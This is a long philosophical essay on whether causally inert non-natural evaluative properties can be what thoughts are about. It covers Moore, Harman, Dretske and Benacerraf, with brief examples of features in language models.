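# Causally inert value and informational theories of evaluative content

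## Non-natural value, causal theories of content, and why they conflict

Evaluative properties, or "value" for short, are properties such as being good, bad, wrong or unjust. On one influential view, non-naturalism, these properties are real, do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and do not reduce to natural properties of the kind that scientists study. Most non-naturalists add that value has no effects. In the philosophy of mind, some of the best-known theories of how a belief or a perception comes to be about one thing and not another appeal to causes. On these theories, a thought is about horses because horses cause thoughts of that type. The two views are in tension because, if value has no effects, it causes no thoughts, and then it is hard to see how a thought could be about value.

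### Moore on goodness

The best-known form of non-naturalism goes back to G. E. Moore. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argues that good cannot be defined. The definition he has in mind would list the parts that make up a thing, rather than report how people use a word. A horse can be defined this way because it has a head, a heart, a liver and four legs in a certain arrangement, and a person who thought of all those parts, so arranged, could think as correctly about a horse as someone who thought of the whole animal. Moore holds that good has no parts, and he compares it to yellow, which nobody can explain to a person who does not already know it.

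Moore's view leaves room for a good deal of definite knowledge about which things are good. He thinks the quality good cannot be defined, but "the good", meaning everything that has that quality, can be. He expects some sentence of the form "intelligence is good, and intelligence alone is good" to turn out true. He also allows that all good things may share some further property, just as all yellow things produce a certain kind of vibration in the light, though that vibration is not what anybody means by "yellow". Moore called the move from "all good things are also pleasant" to "good is simply pleasant" the naturalistic fallacy. The name is a poor one because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out, Moore brings the same charge against people who define goodness as what God commands, where God stands outside nature, so his real target is any attempt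 to reduce goodness to something else.

Moore thinks all such attempts fail because of the open question argument. Suppose "good" meant "something we desire to desire". Then a person who understood the words could not sensibly wonder whether the things we desire to desire are good, any more than she could wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. But she can wonder this, and she might even decide that they are not good. Moore thought the same would happen with pleasure or any other candidate, and he concluded that someone who asks whether a thing is good is thinking of a "unique object", different from all of them.

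The most damaging criticism of this argument concerns its step from concepts to properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) illustrates it with water. The concept of water differs from the concept of H2O, and chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H2O, but the two concepts pick out one property. In the same way, goodness might be pleasantness even though the concepts differ. Derek Parfit, a later non-naturalist, replied that to be water is to be whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which chemists could then identify, whereas to be good is just to be good. The dispute continues. The usual explanation of how "water" came to refer to H2O, when its users knew no chemistry, is that their use of the word stood in the right causal relation to H2O. Extending this causal theory of reference to moral words raises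 two problems for the non-naturalist. It weakens Moore's argument that goodness is a property of its own, and it leaves no obvious way for anyone to think about such a property.

### Why non-naturalists think value inert

A property is causally inert if it has no effects. Moore did not define non-natural properties this way. In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explains that by nature he means the subject matter of the natural sciences and of psychology. He adds that a property is natural if one can imagine it existing by itself in time. He thought most properties of a thing are more like parts of it, so that nothing would be left if they were all taken away, while good is a mere predicate that attaches to the thing. C. D. Broad objected that the roundness and brownness of a penny could hardly exist by themselves either, and Moore gave up the test in 1942.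 Neither criterion mentions causal power, and both leave open whether goodness has effects.

Some later philosophers redefined natural properties in terms of causal power, which makes non-natural properties inert by definition. David Lewis characterised natural properties as those that confer causal powers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* counts the non-naturalist David Enoch among those who take natural properties or facts to be the ones with causal or explanatory power. Russ Shafer-Landau keeps Moore's test, on which natural properties are those the sciences study, so he would need an argument to show that non-natural properties are inert.

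Non-natural value is thought to be causally inert because natural properties already seem to account for every effect. If a bystander is horrified to see a bully beat a child, the force of the blows, the child's cries and the bystander's upbringing explain the horror, and it is not clear what the wrongness of the beating would add. Gilbert Harman used this point to argue against moral properties. A physicist's belief that a proton has just crossed a cloud chamber seems to be explained partly by the proton, whereas upbringing and psychology explain a moral belief without any moral fact. Harman argued that we should believe only in properties needed for such explanations. A non-naturalist can accept that moral properties cause nothing but reject this restriction on what we should believe in. Enoch argues that we cannot deliberate about what to do without supposing that there are normative truths,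 and that this need is as good a ground for belief as the need to explain.

The example rests on the causal closure of the physical world, the principle that any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This principle creates a familiar problem in the philosophy of mind. If pain is not a physical property, it is puzzling how pain could make an arm move when nerves and muscles account for the whole movement. According to *A Critical Assessment of Shafer-Landau's Ethical Non-Naturalism*, Shafer-Landau holds that irreducible moral properties raise a problem with the same structure.

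Erik Wielenberg most openly accepts that value is causally inert. His *Robust Ethics* treats moral properties as epiphenomenal, with no causal power over natural facts, according to *Making Sense of Morality*, a hostile summary on the religious site Moral Apologetics. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that, for Wielenberg, natural facts make things right or wrong. This relation has no further explanation, and he is willing to regard it as a robust kind of causation, comparable to the way God is said to conserve the created world. On this view value may be something like an effect, since an act's deliberate cruelty makes it wrong, but the wrongness then causes nothing.

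Most non-naturalists, but not all, agree that evaluative properties are causally inert. Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, attributes this view to non-naturalists and lists Enoch, Shafer-Landau, Wielenberg, Huemer and W. D. Ross among them. Werner (2020), in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*, names Graham Oddie as an exception. More recently, Baysan, in *Evaluative properties and their non-causal powers*, has proposed that evaluative properties have non-causal powers, which would leave them causally inert. Moore perhaps sides with the majority, since he said that goodness, like a number, has being but does not exist, and numbers are not thought to cause anything.

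### Supervenience, and the natural property that always comes along

An inert property could still be closely tied to the natural world, and naturalists and non-naturalists generally agree that value supervenes on natural properties, meaning that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some natural property. If one lie is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in some natural way, such as in who stood to lose by them. The natural properties that make a thing good or bad, like causing pain, are its base properties. Supervenience alone does not establish that value depends on these properties, only that differences in value come with natural differences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* warns against reading a direction of dependence into the word. Wielenberg's making relation is an attempt to add that direction. Supervenience is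 also a necessary connection, so it needs an explanation. Väyrynen (2016) presents this as a standing challenge to non-naturalists, who must say why value can never vary independently of natural properties if the two are quite different kinds of property.

Supervenience also complicates the idea that value "makes no difference". The beating could not have had the same natural details without being wrong, so we cannot test the idea by keeping those details, removing the wrongness, and asking whether the bystander would still be horrified. The non-naturalist therefore has to mean that an explanation of the horror in natural terms is complete without any mention of wrongness.

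Suikkanen also derives that goodness is necessarily coextensive with an enormous disjunctive property, meaning that the same things have both in every possible case. This matters a great deal for the question of what thoughts are about. In the derivation, D1 is a full description of one possible good thing's natural properties, both the ones it has and the ones it lacks, and D2 to Dn describe every other possible good thing in the same way. Every good thing then has the property of being D1 or D2 or ... or Dn. Nothing else has it, because anything that fits one of these descriptions matches a good thing in every natural respect and so, by supervenience, must also be good.

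Suikkanen counts the disjunctive property as natural because it consists only of natural properties, but others disagree. Frank Jackson goes further and holds that necessarily coextensive properties are identical, which would leave no non-natural goodness to think about. Non-naturalists have to deny this. They can point out that being a triangle with three equal sides and being a triangle with three equal angles seem to be two properties, although no figure could have one without the other. But even if goodness is a separate property, it never occurs without the disjunctive property, and the base properties that make up the disjunction do have effects. Someone who says that a thought is about goodness therefore needs to explain why it is not about the disjunctive property instead.

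### How a state comes to be about something

The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct. The belief that the barn is on fire is about the barn and fire, and it is correct if the barn is burning and mistaken if it is not. Content differs from mere connection because it allows for mistakes, whereas smoke is connected to fire but cannot be mistaken. If a fog machine in a theatre produces something that looks like smoke, the mistake is made by the audience member who believes there is a fire, not by the fog. A theory of content therefore has to explain how a state can be connected to its object closely enough to be about it, yet still sometimes occur when the object is absent.

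Philosophers use the term "tokening" to distinguish an occurrence of a state from its type. A person who thinks of fire at noon and again at midnight has tokened one concept twice.

On a causal theory of content, a mental state is about the property that causes, or reliably causes, its tokenings. Fires cause smoke, and the smoke causes people who see or smell it to think of fire. The thought is about fire because fires reliably cause it. Smoke causes it too, and causal theorists have had to work to explain why the thought is not about smoke.

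On an informational theory, the information a state's tokenings carry fixes its content. A tokening carries information about whatever it makes certain or more probable. Smoke carries information about fire because the probability of a fire given smoke, P(fire | smoke), is higher than P(fire), the probability of a fire when one doesn't know whether there is smoke. An inner state that occurs mostly when there is a fire carries information about fire in the same sense. Causal and informational theories often give the same verdict, since when one event makes another probable, it is usually because the other caused it. But they can give different verdicts, because smoke also makes it probable that there will be ash, and the ash does not cause the smoke.

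Teleosemantics is the theory that a state's content depends on what natural selection, or some comparable process, selected the state or the system that uses it to do. Suppose some animals have an internal state that makes them run from burning grass. Animals with this state outlived those without it and passed it on, so its function is to get them away from fire. On this theory, the state is therefore about fire, even when a cloud of dust triggers it.

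The dust example shows why function appealed to people who had started from causes or information. If both fire and stage fog cause a thought, a simple causal theorist seems bound to say that the thought is about fire-or-fog, so a theatregoer frightened by the fog would not be mistaken. Simple informational theories have the same problem. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, the two most influential philosophers in this tradition, each added conditions to allow for error.

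These definitions are not limited to brains. A neural network is a computer program that passes its input, such as a sentence, through successive layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A list of *n* activations is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, the network's activation space at that layer. A direction in this space corresponds to a pattern in the list, where some numbers are high, some are low, and the rest don't matter. A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction of this sort, that responds to a recognisable kind of input. A feature's strength is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching component of its direction. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* the direction, the strength is *h · d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + ... + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ. The feature is active when an input pushes this sum above some threshold, and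 each such occasion is a tokening of the feature.

Suppose a feature in a language model is active on accounts of theft and betrayal, and the researchers who found it label it "wrongdoing". The label reflects what they noticed and does not settle what the feature is about, which could be wrongness, harm, or the vocabulary of complaint. Suppose the feature is also active on a recorded message telling a caller that he has dialled the wrong number. That activation is a mistake if the feature is about wrongness, but not if it is about a family of words. Theories of content are supposed to decide between these possibilities, and the causal inertness of wrongness looks like an obstacle to saying that the feature is about wrongness.

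### Three claims

The difficulty takes the form of three claims, each with a good deal in its favour, that seem unable to be true together:

1. Inertness: evaluative properties have no effects.
2. Connection: a state is about a property only if that property stands in the right causal or informational relation to the state's tokenings.
3. Evaluative content: some states are about value.

If Connection requires a causal relation, no state can be about a property with no effects, because such a property causes no tokenings. Evaluative content is then impossible, so Werner calls causal theories a non-starter for non-naturalists. If Connection requires only an informational relation, the three claims strictly contradict each other only with a further premise, that no state can carry information about a property with no effects. People often take this premise for granted because smoke carries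 information about fire by being an effect of it, but it is a substantive claim.

Ordinary cases make Connection appealing. Werner has many beliefs about his cat, Zooey. Several facts help explain why they are about Zooey and not about Werner's partner or another cat: Werner often sees Zooey, a causal chain leads from the cat to the beliefs, and the people around Werner use the name for the same animal. If goodness is causally inert, no such explanation seems available for beliefs about it. Enoch, himself a non-naturalist, asks how the word "good" comes to refer to such a property rather than to another property or to none.

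Non-naturalists can hardly deny that some mental states are about value. Moore says that everybody is constantly aware of the notion of good, and his open question argument works only if people who ask whether pleasure is good have goodness in mind. If no mental state is about value, then no non-naturalist has ever had a belief about value, including the belief that it is non-natural.

Moore's doctrine that good is simple makes the conflict harder to resolve. There are no chimaeras to cause anyone's thoughts, yet Moore can explain to a person who has never heard of one that it is an animal with the head and body of a lioness, a goat's head growing from the middle of its back and a snake for a tail. A causal theorist can use the same explanation. Lions, goats and snakes have caused thoughts of themselves, and a thinker combines these into the thought of a chimaera. Moore denies that the thought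 of good can be built this way, because good has no parts. Whatever connects a mind to goodness must therefore do so directly.

The puzzle about content is more basic than an older puzzle about knowledge, with which it is easily confused. Critics of non-naturalism have long asked how anyone could know about properties that have no effects. If they are right, our evaluative beliefs are unjustified. But an unjustified belief can still be about something, just as a wild guess about the number of stones on a distant moon is still about that moon. As Werner describes the challenge about content, non-naturalism may make it impossible to have beliefs about value at all, justified or not.

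Philosophers have five ways to respond. Some accept Inertness and Connection and give up evaluative content, so that the states people take to be about value are about natural properties or about nothing. Others try to keep all three claims by arguing that a state can carry information about a property that did not cause it, which would make an informational version of Connection consistent with the other two claims. Naturalists hold that evaluative properties are natural properties with causes and effects, so they deny Inertness and count value among the causes of our judgements about it. Defenders of moral perception hold that we can perceive value through the natural facts that ground it, since those facts affect the senses. A fifth group rejects Connection and looks for something other than causes or information to fix evaluative content. They may appeal to the part a concept plays in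 deciding what to do, or to reference magnetism, the thesis that when several properties fit the use of a term, it refers to the one that marks the most fundamental similarity.

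## The case that no state can be about an inert property

### The argument from causes

A very simple causal theory of content implies that no concept refers to a causally inert property. Werner states one on which a concept C refers to a property F if and only if "tokenings of C tend to be caused by F". If wrongness causes nothing, it does not tend to cause tokenings of the concept people express with the word "wrong", or of any other concept, so no concept refers to it. The same reasoning applies to goodness and injustice. Werner leaves open which kind of causal relation matters, since wrongness, if inert, stands in none, and he concludes that any causal theory will be "a non-starter for the non-naturalist".

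More sophisticated causal theories do not change this. They are designed to allow for mistakes, as when a fox at dusk causes the thought of a dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe counted only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Robert Rupert has proposed that a concept of a natural kind refers to whichever kind triggers it most efficiently. Suppose an animal meets six dogs, three foxes and four wolves, and four of the dogs, all three foxes and one wolf trigger a certain inner symbol. The symbol then refers to foxes, because they trigger it at the highest rate, even though dogs have triggered it more times. Both proposals select from the causes of a state, so neither can add a property that was never among them.

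Teleosemantics looks more promising, because a function can concern something that has no effects. In Werner's example, natural selection may have favoured creatures who could grasp addition and division, although addition never caused anything. But he thinks the theory gives the non-naturalist the wrong result for moral concepts. Neil Sinclair has argued that their evolutionary function is to coordinate behaviour, and whether a way of behaving helped our ancestors survive and reproduce is a natural matter. A non-naturalist might reply that the behaviour evolution favoured happens to be the behaviour that is right. But Werner points out that this match would not make the concepts refer to rightness, because the natural property would still be what explains why people have them.

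Enoch's version of the challenge assumes no particular theory of content. On his own view, goodness is both causally inert and response-independent, meaning that it does not depend on how anyone reacts to it, and he asks how the word "good" then "manages to latch onto that property". Because goodness is inert, it has no effects that could tie the word to it. Because it is response-independent, the non-naturalist also cannot say that goodness is whatever people would approve of on reflection, in which case their approval could tie the word to it even if goodness had no effects.

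The argument from causal theories has a gap. It relies on one half of Werner's simple theory, the claim that a concept refers to a property *only if* the property tends to cause its tokenings. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor did not claim this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they offered causal conditions that are sufficient for a state to have a certain content, so other states could get their contents in other ways. None of their theories strictly contradicts non-naturalism, but a causal theorist who allows exceptions ought to have a reason for them. The encyclopedia finds it ad hoc to exempt thoughts of unicorns, which would be physical objects if they existed, while thoughts of abstract objects seem to have a better claim to exemption. The non-naturalist therefore has to show that value is a legitimate exception.

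### The burning cat

So far the argument has relied on the non-naturalists' own admission that value is inert. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, gives a reason to accept this whatever one thinks of non-naturalism. In his example, you round a corner and see some children soak a cat in petrol and set it alight. You can see that this is wrong without working it out. To explain why you had that thought, we may have to assume that the children really were burning a cat and that you have a certain moral sensibility, but it seems we don't have to assume that burning the cat was wrong. Harman says that the truth or falsity of your judgement seems "completely irrelevant" to the explanation.

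The word "observation" can mean either what you observed, that the act is wrong, or the event of your thinking so. A moral principle can explain why the act is wrong, namely that it causes needless suffering, but it does not seem to explain why you had the thought. In the cloud chamber, the physicist's theory explains the proton, the proton explains the vapour trail, and the trail explains his thought. The moral principle explains the wrongness of the act, but the wrongness explains nothing further. Harman considers the possibility that the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, so that the wrongness helped to cause what you saw. He replies that they were probably moved by their belief that it was wrong.

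Harman's argument was about evidence, and he did not conclude that moral thoughts lack moral content. He held that a concept is what it is because of its place in a theory or system of beliefs, and that people who hold a moral view can, in that sense, perceive wrongness. Turning his argument into one about content means replacing his account of concepts with a causal theory. On such a theory, a thought is about whatever explains its tokenings in the right way, so if wrongness does not help explain the thoughts people express with "wrong", those thoughts are not about wrongness.

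Baysan (2024), in *Arguing About Moral Causation*, illustrates Harman's point by supposing that your judgement is false. Perhaps the children were burning one cat to rescue five others, which made it permissible. You would still have thought it wrong. By itself this shows little, since the physicist would also have thought "proton" if something else had made the trail. But when the physicist is right, the proton is one of the causes of the thought, whereas Harman claims that wrongness is not a cause of your judgement even when you are right. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon reply that it is, but anyone who accepts that value is inert must reject this reply.

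### Building the thought out of simpler ones

Causal theorists also have to explain how people think about unicorns, which have never caused anything, and a non-naturalist might hope that the explanation will work for value too. One of two candidates described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appeals to laws instead of actual causes. A law can connect unicorns with thoughts of unicorns even though there are none, presumably because unicorns would cause such thoughts if they existed. According to the non-naturalist, by contrast, there are plenty of good things, but their goodness would cause nothing however many of them there were.

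The other explanation is that the thought combines other thoughts. The thought of a unicorn, for example, might consist of the thoughts of a horse, of a horn and of the horse having the horn, each of which has ordinary causes. Moore's doctrine that good is simple rules out this explanation for the thought of good, just as it did when he contrasted good with the chimaera. The problem arises because good, as Moore conceives it, is both simple and without effects. He thought that yellow was simple too, but yellow things affect people's eyes, so a causal theorist does not need to build the thought of yellow out of other thoughts.

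The claim that no state can be about an inert property turns one of Moore's own arguments against him. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he says that "good" either stands for something simple, stands for something complex, as "horse" does, or means nothing, in which case there is no such subject as ethics. He rejects the last option because everyone understands the question "Is this good?", and a person asking it is in a different state of mind from a person asking whether the thing is pleasant. Someone who accepts the claim about inert properties can accept Moore's three options but reject the one he chose. "Good" then either stands for a complex property whose parts have effects or means nothing. Moore's remark about states of mind does not rule out either option. Two different states can be about one property, as thoughts of water and thoughts of H2O are, and two states can differ without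 either being about anything, as relief differs from boredom.

A non-naturalist could give up the claim that good is simple and define it in other terms. If reasons are the fundamental evaluative notion, as one influential view holds, perhaps to be good is to be something there is reason to want. Suikkanen explains why no such definition will help. Either the definition uses only non-evaluative words, in which case "good" refers to a natural property and naturalism is true, or it includes an evaluative word such as "reason". If it does, we have to ask how that word came to refer to an inert property. If the answer is another definition, the same choice comes up again, without end.

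Suikkanen also considers a description that picks out goodness without defining it. On this proposal, "good" might refer to the non-natural property that most of a certain set of sample acts share. The description contains no evaluative word, but Suikkanen asks how the phrase "non-natural property" came to refer to what it does. If people understand the phrase directly, he finds it difficult to see how direct understanding could succeed here when it could not connect people with goodness.

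This reply seems too quick. One can explain "non-natural" as "not among the properties that the sciences study", which uses only a negation and words for things that have effects. Anyone who offers the argument must also be able to understand "property that has no effects", since the argument is about such properties. The more serious objection is that the description fits too many properties. If the samples are acts of kindness, they may share rightness as well as goodness, which non-naturalists usually count as two properties. They also share a contrived property that Suikkanen describes, being good in our region of space and time and cruel everywhere else. Singling out goodness requires either an evaluative description, which restarts the regress, or a principle like reference magnetism, which is not a description.

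A last possibility is to use all our moral convictions as the description, so that "good", "wrong" and the rest refer to whatever would make our most carefully considered moral beliefs true. Suikkanen has two objections. First, goodness is necessarily coextensive with the enormous disjunctive property, so the same beliefs come out true whichever of the two "good" refers to. Second, Hilary Putnam showed that truth restricts reference very little, because we can change what all our words refer to at once and keep the same sentences true. If "Eating meat is wrong" is true, it can stay true when "eating meat" refers to trench coats and "is wrong" refers to being fashionable, as long as "killing" and the other words get new referents to match.

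### Numbers

The argument may seem to prove too much, since numbers cause nothing either, yet people think about them from early childhood. *Mathematical Truth* (Benacerraf 1973) is the classic statement of the difficulty. Benacerraf compares "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number is the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it, as 28 is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14.) The sentences seem to have the same form, so if cities make the first true, numbers should make the second true. But Benacerraf also favours a causal account of knowledge. For Hermione to know that the black object she is holding is a truffle, its being a truffle must, in the normal case, be part of the causal explanation of her belief. He adds a causal theory of reference, so the link between a person and what she knowingly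 says is "doubly causal". If numbers are what people normally take them to be, they have no such link to anyone.

Benacerraf took it for granted that people know some arithmetic, and complained that philosophers had no account of mathematics that explained both its truth and our knowledge of it. The same attitude seems right about content. It is far more certain that people can think about the number seven than that any particular theory of content is correct. So if numbers exist and cause nothing, the causal theory cannot hold for every thought.

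If causes do not connect thought with numbers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conceptual role semantics might. On this view, the meaning of a term depends on its relations to other terms. Addition shows how this might work. Suppose a person accepts, for all whole numbers from 0 upwards, that *x* + 0 = *x* and that *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1. She can then work out that 3 + 1 is (3 + 0) + 1, which is 4, and that 3 + 2 is (3 + 1) + 1, which is 5. The two equations settle every sum in this way, so addition is the only operation that satisfies both. Her use of "+" can therefore determine what it stands for, although addition never caused her to do anything.

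Value probably has no counterpart to these equations. For Ralph Wedgwood, the distinctive rule for "ought" is that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something also intends to do it. Werner objects that such a rule covers what follows from the judgement but not when to make it, so it does not determine which acts the word applies to. One could add rules that do, for example that one ought never to cause needless pain, but Suikkanen's dilemma about definitions applies to these rules as well. If they were complete and used only natural terms, they would settle every case, as the equations do, but they would then seem to pick out the natural property shared by all the acts that fit them at least as much as an inert property that accompanies it. If they used evaluative terms, those terms would need rules of their own.

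Harman sees another difference between ethics and mathematics: physicists use mathematics to explain observations, so observations support mathematics indirectly, whereas nobody seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation. Harman's concern is again evidence, but the contrast matters for content too. Suppose we relax the causal theory so that a state can be about whatever helps explain its tokenings, whether or not it causes them. Numbers then pass the test. A child with four marbles in one hand and three in the other counts seven, and part of the explanation is that four and three make seven. Value fails the test if Harman is right. A non-naturalist could still dispute this without giving value any effects, since, as Baysan notes, something might be indispensable to explanations without being indispensable to causes.

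The comparison with numbers favours the non-naturalist in one respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* mentions a separate problem that Benacerraf raised, that numbers can be identified with sets in several ways. Two can be the set whose only member is one, or the set whose members are zero and one, and the truths of arithmetic stay the same. Nobody infers that we cannot think about two. So perhaps it does not matter that moral truths stay the same whether "good" refers to goodness or to the disjunctive property. But a natural response to the problem about sets is that there is nothing more to being two than coming after one and before three. Moore could hardly say something similar about good, because he held that it is a unique object of thought, distinct from anything that might take its place.

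Kurt Gödel thought that people have something like a perception of mathematical objects, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Defenders of moral intuition could say the same about moral principles. Benacerraf objected that the analogy with perception has little content until someone explains the link between our minds and the objects. We have the beginnings of such an explanation for physical things, and it is causal. Non-naturalists who rely on intuition face the same objection, and it also bears on Werner's positive theory, which ties the reference of a concept to the way people justify beliefs that use it. Defenders of moral perception appeal to other inert things that might serve as models, including absences and affordances (the possibilities for action that things offer).

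### What evaluative thoughts would be about

Given the example of numbers, a defender of the argument cannot claim to have shown that thought about inert properties is impossible. She can still say that nobody has explained how people think about value, and that the best explanation of how they think about numbers does not carry over. If she is right to give up on an explanation, she has to say what people are doing when they think that burning the cat is wrong.

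A defender of this argument might say that people who call something wrong are thinking about base properties, such as the cat's pain or the children's cruelty, which do cause their thoughts. Many of these thoughts would then be true, and it would be easy to explain why people have them. But some moral disagreements would disappear. Suppose suffering causes one person's use of "wrong" and disobedience causes another's. When the first person denies that a harmless act of disobedience is wrong and the second insists that it is, both are correct, because they are talking about different properties. It is also hard to see why these thoughts would still count as evaluative. A naturalist can answer that the base property is itself wrongness, but the defender can't, because she has accepted that wrongness has no effects.

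A second option is that the thoughts are about nothing. This resembles what Harman calls extreme nihilism, on which nothing is right or wrong and we should abandon morality as an atheist abandons religion. Harman finds nihilism hard to accept because it implies that slavery is not unjust, though he adds that people once found it hard to believe that the earth was round. The view that the thoughts are about nothing is stranger than nihilism, because it leaves the nihilist unable to state her own view. If "unjust" stands for no property, then "Slavery is not unjust" is as defective as "Slavery is unjust". An atheist, by contrast, can say what it would take for there to be a god.

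The third option is expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing anything, which Harman discusses as "moderate nihilism". On this view, a person who calls the burning wrong is expressing a feeling or issuing something like a command, so asking which property her judgement is about is as confused as asking what "Alas!" describes. Expressivism fits the argument well because it explains why wrongness plays no part in causing moral judgements and lets people go on making them. It also explains Moore's observation that asking whether a thing is good feels different from asking whether it is pleasant, because the first question involves an attitude that the second does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore conceded in 1942 that C. L. Stevenson's version of expressivism had as good a claim to be true as his own view, but he later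 took this back and said he could not imagine what had made him consider it.

Harman argues against expressivism by pointing out that people talk as though moral judgements could be true and as though they knew some of them. A person who would much rather go to the beach may still say that she knows she ought to keep a promise. Peter Geach raised a more technical objection. A person who says "If the children did something wrong, they should apologise" expresses no disapproval of the children, yet "wrong" seems to mean the same as in "The children did something wrong". Expressivists have worked for decades to explain what the word contributes when nobody is expressing disapproval.

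The argument carries over to neural networks without much change, since causal theorists hold that a purely physical system can have states with content of their own. If value is inert, wrongness is not among the causes of a language model feature that is active on accounts of theft and betrayal. The feature might have no content, or it might be about harm or deceit. But a language model receives only text, so a causal theorist would have to explain why the feature is not about the words people use to describe harm or deceit. A similar problem arises for people, because whenever a dog causes a thought through the eyes, so does its image on the retina.

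An expressivist would pay more attention to how the feature affects the network's output. Researchers could raise its activation artificially and see whether the replies become more condemning. If the replies did, that would show that the feature helps to produce condemning language, but not that the network disapproves of anything. Without an attitude like disapproval, there would be nothing for the feature to express.

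## Whether carrying information about value requires being caused by it

When used against informational theories, the argument that no state can be about an inert property assumes that a state can carry information only about things that have effects. Barometers give a reason to doubt this. A drop in air pressure makes the needle fall and, some hours later, brings a storm. The needle carries information about the storm, although the storm did not move it. A non-naturalist could likewise say that a thought carries information about an act's wrongness without being caused by it, and so accept an informational theory of content without giving value any effects.

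### One transmitter and two receivers

Dretske set out the best-known definition of this kind of information in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In the definition, *r* is a signal, *s* is the thing the signal concerns, F is a property, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities:

*r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

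A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading and what the driver already knows (*k*), it is certain that there is some. Because *k* varies between people, the same message can give one person more information than another. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a chess player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that other pieces block every remaining square but one, she also learns where the knight is.

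Dretske requires certainty, not just high probability, partly so that information survives copying. Under his xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, each of two steps could meet that threshold while the probability that the last copy matched the original fell below it. He also requires the probabilities to rest on a law, not a coincidence. If two telephones in different towns always rang together by accident, neither ring would carry information about the other.

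This definition does not mention causes, and Dretske held that information can pass between two points "even if there is no direct physical link" joining them. *What is Shannon information?* (Lombardi, Holik and Vanni 2015) illustrates the kind of case he had in mind with a source that feeds two physically isolated television sets. What appears on one set is correlated with what appears on the other because both depend on the source, yet nothing travels between them. Anyone who watches the first set can work out what is on the second. If the second set is further from the source, the first even carries information about what the second is going to show.

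Lombardi and colleagues find this odd. We normally speak of communication when an action in one place has consequences in another, and nothing anyone does to the first television will change the picture on the second. They distinguish an epistemic interpretation of information, on which it is enough that one could learn about the second set by looking at the first, from a physical interpretation, on which a signal has to travel between them. *No communication without manipulation* develops the physical interpretation by making a causal link a condition of communication.

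The non-naturalist can accept these points about communication, because she claims only that a state can be informative about wrongness, as a barometer's needle is informative about a storm. The manipulation test is also hard to apply to value. One can tamper with one television without affecting another that receives the same broadcast, but nobody can change whether an act is wrong without changing its natural properties, and changing those will often change what people think of the act. Some philosophers conclude from facts like this that value has effects. A defender of inertness has to reply that the natural change makes the difference to what people think.

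### Base properties in the transmitter's place

When a bystander sees a bully beat a child, the force of the blows and the child's cries cause her horror. The same facts make the beating wrong, so they play the role of the transmitter, and the horror and the wrongness are the two receivers. Dretske did not have value in mind, but his definition applies unchanged. Let N be a description of the beating's natural properties full enough that, by supervenience, anything that fits it is wrong. The probability that something is wrong, given that it fits N, is then 1. If the bystander's state carries the information that the beating fits N, then by the xerox principle it also carries the information that the beating is wrong, provided this was not already certain. The principle applies even though only the link between her state and N is causal. The link from N to wrongness is also more reliable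 than any link between two televisions, because either set may break down, whereas nothing could fit N without being wrong.

Dretske's account of how information causes a belief suggests that information about an inert property could still affect what someone thinks. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If this pattern causes your belief that he has arrived, Dretske says that the information caused it. If any knock at all would have caused the belief, the information did not. So the property of the signal that carries the information has to be what causes the belief. The sight and sound of the beating could carry information about wrongness and cause a belief in this way, although wrongness itself causes nothing. In Dretske's example the friend did cause the knocks, so extending the account to inert properties goes beyond anything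 Dretske claimed.

Non-naturalists have used the same structure to explain why moral beliefs tend to be true. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favoured people whose evaluative beliefs steered them towards what helped them survive, so the beliefs it favoured were at least roughly right. Philosophers call this a "third factor" explanation because the beliefs match the evaluative facts through the connection each has to survival, though neither produces the other. Wielenberg's version is closer still to the two televisions. He suggests that a person's cognitive faculties both give her moral rights and enable her to believe that she has them, so anyone able to hold this belief is correct.

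Critics such as Sharon Street object that these explanations rely on a moral premise. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and a person who doubted all her moral beliefs would doubt that too. Enoch can reply that nobody can show that any of their faculties, including sight, are reliable without relying on some of the beliefs those faculties produce. Whoever is right, a third factor explains less about content than about knowledge. Enoch and Wielenberg start with beliefs that are already about goodness or rights and explain why so many of them are true. Their explanations do not help us determine whether a belief is about goodness or about what promotes survival.

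A more serious difficulty is that, on Dretske's definition, far too many things carry information about value. A security camera recording that shows the beating in enough detail carries the information that something wrong is happening, but nobody would say that the recording is about wrongness. Dretske deals with the same problem elsewhere by distinguishing perception from belief. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with information about its colour, its size and the orange beside it. The belief that it is an apple keeps only the first piece of information and discards the rest. Dretske calls this discarding "digitalization" and thinks that nothing counts as recognition or classification without it.

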